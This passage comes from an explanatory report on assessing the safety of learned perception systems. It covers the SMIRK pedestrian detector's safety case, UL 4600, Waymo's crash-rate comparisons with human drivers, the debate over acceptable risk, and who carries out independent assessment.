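| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone failed the third requirement, so the safety case depends on the check for unfamiliar images. This check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. Let x be the original image, x′ the reconstruction and n the number of values in each. The check rejects the image if

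(1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² > 0.004

An autoencoder reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an image is unfamiliar. In this test, the check based on that error rejected all the cubes and pyramids that stood in for harmless objects.

Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a harmless object, chosen so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and none of the objects, but it still hit two pedestrians who had started only 15 and 20 metres from the car.

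The gaps that Borg and colleagues acknowledge are large. SMIRK's operational design domain is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. The simulator offered few harmless objects, so they consider the negative examples especially weak. A system that ignores a cube may still brake for a deer. They also switched off the check for unfamiliar images within 10 metres because its results there were highly unreliable.

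### An assessor's procedure

An assessor can start by writing out the manufacturer's claim with all its conditions. For example, "SMIRK is safe" becomes "SMIRK is safe on one simulated road in good weather." Comparing each requirement with its test can also reveal discrepancies. SMIRK's written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image runs, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. The measured rate of 2.3% meets the limit in the table but not the written requirement, so either the requirement or the conclusion has to change.

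**The safety case should list its assumptions.** The tolerance for missed pedestrians relies on an attentive driver, so it would not apply to a driverless car. The system also relies on the radar detecting every pedestrian first. The 93% limit comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and Borg and colleagues then checked that it worked for SMIRK. An assessor should instead ask for a limit derived from the hazard.

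**A reviewer should look for evidence against each assumption.** The check for unfamiliar images relies on the assumption that anything unlike the training data is not a person. The published results contradict this. The check caused 2,762 additional missed detections, all within 50 metres of the car, and 92% of them were of the same figure, a male construction worker. The training data contained no construction workers.

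Borg and colleagues reported detailed results for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and found that the requirements still held. They did not report such results for the worker. If he appeared in about as many close images as the child, SMIRK missed him in between 8% and 9% of them, which exceeds the 7% limit even though the overall figure is 3.2%. The consequences could be worse than the percentage suggests, because SMIRK permanently treats a rejected object as harmless, so one wrong rejection can prevent braking altogether. The system tests included the worker in only four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios, and SMIRK braked in all four.

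An assessor should check that the test data are independent. SMIRK does fairly well because the developers kept images from the same sequence together, used different human figures for training and verification, and left the final tests to engineers from another company. But all the images came from one simulator and one kind of road, and the testers belonged to the same project as the developers. An assessor could ask for a few hundred images from a different simulator or, better, a real camera.

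The manufacturer should write down the **grounds for withdrawing approval** before release, while nobody is under pressure to keep a service running. For the camera at the robot cell, these might include one confirmed miss that leaves a person within reach of a moving arm, a change to untested work clothing, and a sunlit share above the one in the requirement. If the manufacturer cannot name any result that would change its conclusion, the claim is too vague to approve.

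### What UL 4600 adds

While AMLAS covers the learned component, UL 4600 covers the whole product and its use, including maintenance, updates and the people who work with it. UL 4600 is a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, first published in 2020. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the developer has to address the relevant ones in the safety case. For SMIRK, such a list might have prompted someone to ask about a pedestrian who has fallen over. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular test.

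UL 4600 also requires an assessment by someone independent of the development team. In addition, it requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements used to check whether a specific claim still holds in operation. For example, if a robotaxi company claims that its cars remain stopped while a school bus has its red lights on, the indicator could be the number of times a car moves off per 1,000 encounters. A value above the limit set for the indicator disproves the claim, even if no car has hit a child.

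Addressing every item on UL 4600's lists doesn't guarantee a good safety case, because the evidence may be poor and a new kind of hazard may not be listed. An approver should therefore treat conformity with the standard as a sign that the case is complete enough to examine.

### Waymo's crash record

After release, crash rates can be used to test the conclusion of a safety case. In the United States, this is currently possible only for Waymo, because other operators publish little or no mileage data.

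Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and divides crashes into 11 types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at junctions.

A later update by Waymo extends the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It uses the published method, but the new figures have not been peer reviewed. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and mileage in the same areas, excluding motorways, with more weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, Waymo adjusts the human figure upwards, because people fail to report an estimated 32% of them to the police.

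| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages and differences. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals for Waymo's counts and treat the human figures as known, so they account for chance variation in those counts but not for errors in the human benchmark. The benchmark's adjustment for unreported crashes may be wrong, but it can't explain the result, because the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74% without it.

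Waymo's researchers chose the methods and the company supplied the mileage, so an outside check is valuable. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) handled the reporting problem differently, by reading the description of each crash and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. By this measure, driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers from 2021 to 2024. The judgements are subjective, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each one. The mileage still came from Waymo.

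The results by city vary more. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* puts Waymo's crash rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, but only 35% below in San Francisco and 4% above in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own update shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash. The IIHS study also used human crash rates for the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gave more weight to the busier districts where its cars drive. These differences may explain much of the gap, but they also show how much a result can depend on the benchmark.

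The average human driver is a modest standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a stricter comparison by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, based on insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance. Nobody has yet made a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because there is no public data on how many miles they drive.

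### What a good average leaves open

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, but it is much less informative about rare conditions. The comparison includes no driving in snow, by Waymo's cars or by humans, because the cities it covers get almost none. It also excludes motorways, so it gives no information about the cars that drove into closed motorway lanes.

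The reduction in crashes varies by type. Waymo's cars were in 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. They were in 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against an expected 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The first months of data from a new city are weak evidence about serious injuries. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta over 8.6 million miles. At the human rate, we would expect about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, with a 15% chance of none. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) gave an earlier expected figure of only 1.2, at 5.4 million miles. The reductions in injury and airbag crashes in Atlanta are more convincing because those crashes are more frequent.

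Because Waymo combines all its releases, the average can also obscure a new version's poor safety record. Suppose a new version drives 5 million miles and has serious crashes as often as human drivers do. It would probably add one crash to the record, and the overall reduction would fall from 95% to 93%. Few readers would notice, although the new version would be far more dangerous than the old ones.

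Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare fatal crashes. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies to a system that has not changed and has had no deaths.

Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that happens to end well, such as the school-bus passings that led to a recall.

### How safe is safe enough?

Developers usually aim for "absence of unreasonable risk", which is also the test in the UN rules. Waymo argues that no single measure can establish this. Before each release, it checks hardware, driving behaviour and operations against separate criteria, and it later uses the crash record to see whether those checks worked. Its evidence includes reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated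 them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

Using several kinds of evidence is sensible, because each has different weaknesses. But the company also decides what counts as unreasonable risk, and the public can't see most of the criteria. Readers can use the crash data to work out whether Waymo is safer than the average driver, but not what result would have stopped a release.

Koopman, the principal author of UL 4600, argues that a good average is not enough. In his view, fewer crashes overall do not excuse specific unsafe behaviour, just as a clean record does not permit a human driver to pass a stopped school bus. He also argues that fewer crashes do not justify moving risk onto vulnerable people. Suppose robotaxis reduced road deaths in a city from 100 to 60 a year but raised pedestrian deaths from 20 to 30. Total deaths would fall by 40%, but pedestrians, who may never use a robotaxi,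 would face 50% more risk.

Waymo's record shows no such shift for pedestrians as a whole. Its cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93. The comparison does not separately count smaller groups, such as children boarding buses or workers behind traffic cones, so it could miss a higher risk to them. Koopman's objection is therefore compatible with the crash data, and a safety case needs a specific claim for each of these groups.

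Others argue that delay also leads to deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled different release dates and found that releasing cars early, when they are only slightly safer than human drivers, could prevent more harm than waiting a long time for much safer ones. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human*, the association's head complains that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting the toll of human driving. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) instead argues that this toll shows the human standard is too low for both human and automated drivers.

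Delay causes harm if the average safety benefit holds. At the rates in Waymo's update, replacing 10 million miles of its driving with ordinary human driving would lead to about two more crashes with serious injuries. But this argument depends on a crash record, which a new system doesn't have before its release. It is also an argument against stopping a whole service, and approvers can often restrict part of the service instead. For example, keeping robotaxis away from school buses during school runs would preserve most of the average benefit. Koopman's demand and the argument against delay therefore conflict less often than they appear to in the debate.

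### Flexible safety cases or fixed tests

The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, considers the 2026 UN rules only a beginning. The negotiations support that view. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* records that the carmakers' association OICA welcomed the rules as a bridge between different certification systems but wanted further harmonisation. In May 2026, experts were still discussing whether "other road user" should include animals. Some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

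A flexible safety case can handle such open questions. A manufacturer selling in rural Sweden can include elk, while one running a city shuttle can focus on dogs. Manufacturers can also cover new technology without waiting for years of negotiations. The drawback is that they choose their own limits, as SMIRK's two limits for repeated misses illustrate. Two approvers may also reach different verdicts on the same case, and a small authority may lack the specialists to challenge a large company.

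Fixed tests apply the same limit to everyone and give results that others can reproduce. They also make it harder for a company to explain away a bad result. But SMIRK braked in all 25 of its pedestrian scenarios, so it would have passed a fixed test of that kind despite the problem with the construction worker, which only the detailed results in the safety case reveal.

An approver can combine the two by setting a short list of compulsory tests and choosing further tests after reading the safety case. For SMIRK, the further tests would include people in work clothing. The manufacturer should not know the exact scenarios beforehand.

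### Who does the assessing

| Product | Who judges it before use | How independent they are |
|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicle in the EU | A national approval authority, usually with test reports from a technical service | The authority is public; the manufacturer normally pays for the tests |
| Automated vehicle in the US | The manufacturer; some states for permits | No independent federal judgement before release |
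| Most machines in the EU | The manufacturer | None required |
| Machines and safety components that need third-party assessment in the EU | A notified body | Separate from the manufacturer, which chooses and pays it |
| Robot cell in the US | The supplier and the employer | None required by federal law |

Vehicle makers in the EU must therefore satisfy a public authority before the first sale, while most machine makers need no outside assessment. The hazards partly explain this difference, since a robotaxi endangers people who never agreed to be near it, whereas a robot cell has a fence and trained staff. The difference is harder to justify for a learned person detector, because workers depend on it as much as pedestrians depend on a car's cameras. Its manufacturer may still avoid outside assessment if the narrow reading of "self-evolving" prevails.

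Even an honest assessor may feel pressure to approve a product when the manufacturer is paying, because the company can take its next product to a more lenient assessor. Approval is more credible if the assessor can see failed tests as well as successful ones, choose some of the test data, and publish the reasons for its decision. The assessor also needs people who understand machine learning, because others may check only whether the documents are complete.

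The data also need independent checking. Teoh and colleagues had to rely on Waymo's own mileage and on brief crash descriptions, and they warn that reading every description will become impossible as fleets grow. They call for better national data on crashes and mileage. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that Dr Slotkin, who urges policymakers to plan for more automated vehicles, also wants federal rules for independent verification of the data. Factory incident reports give an outside assessor even less information, since they need not state a robot's operating hours. A buyer who wants an independent judgement has to require it in the purchase contract, along with access to the test data and the right to choose the assessor.
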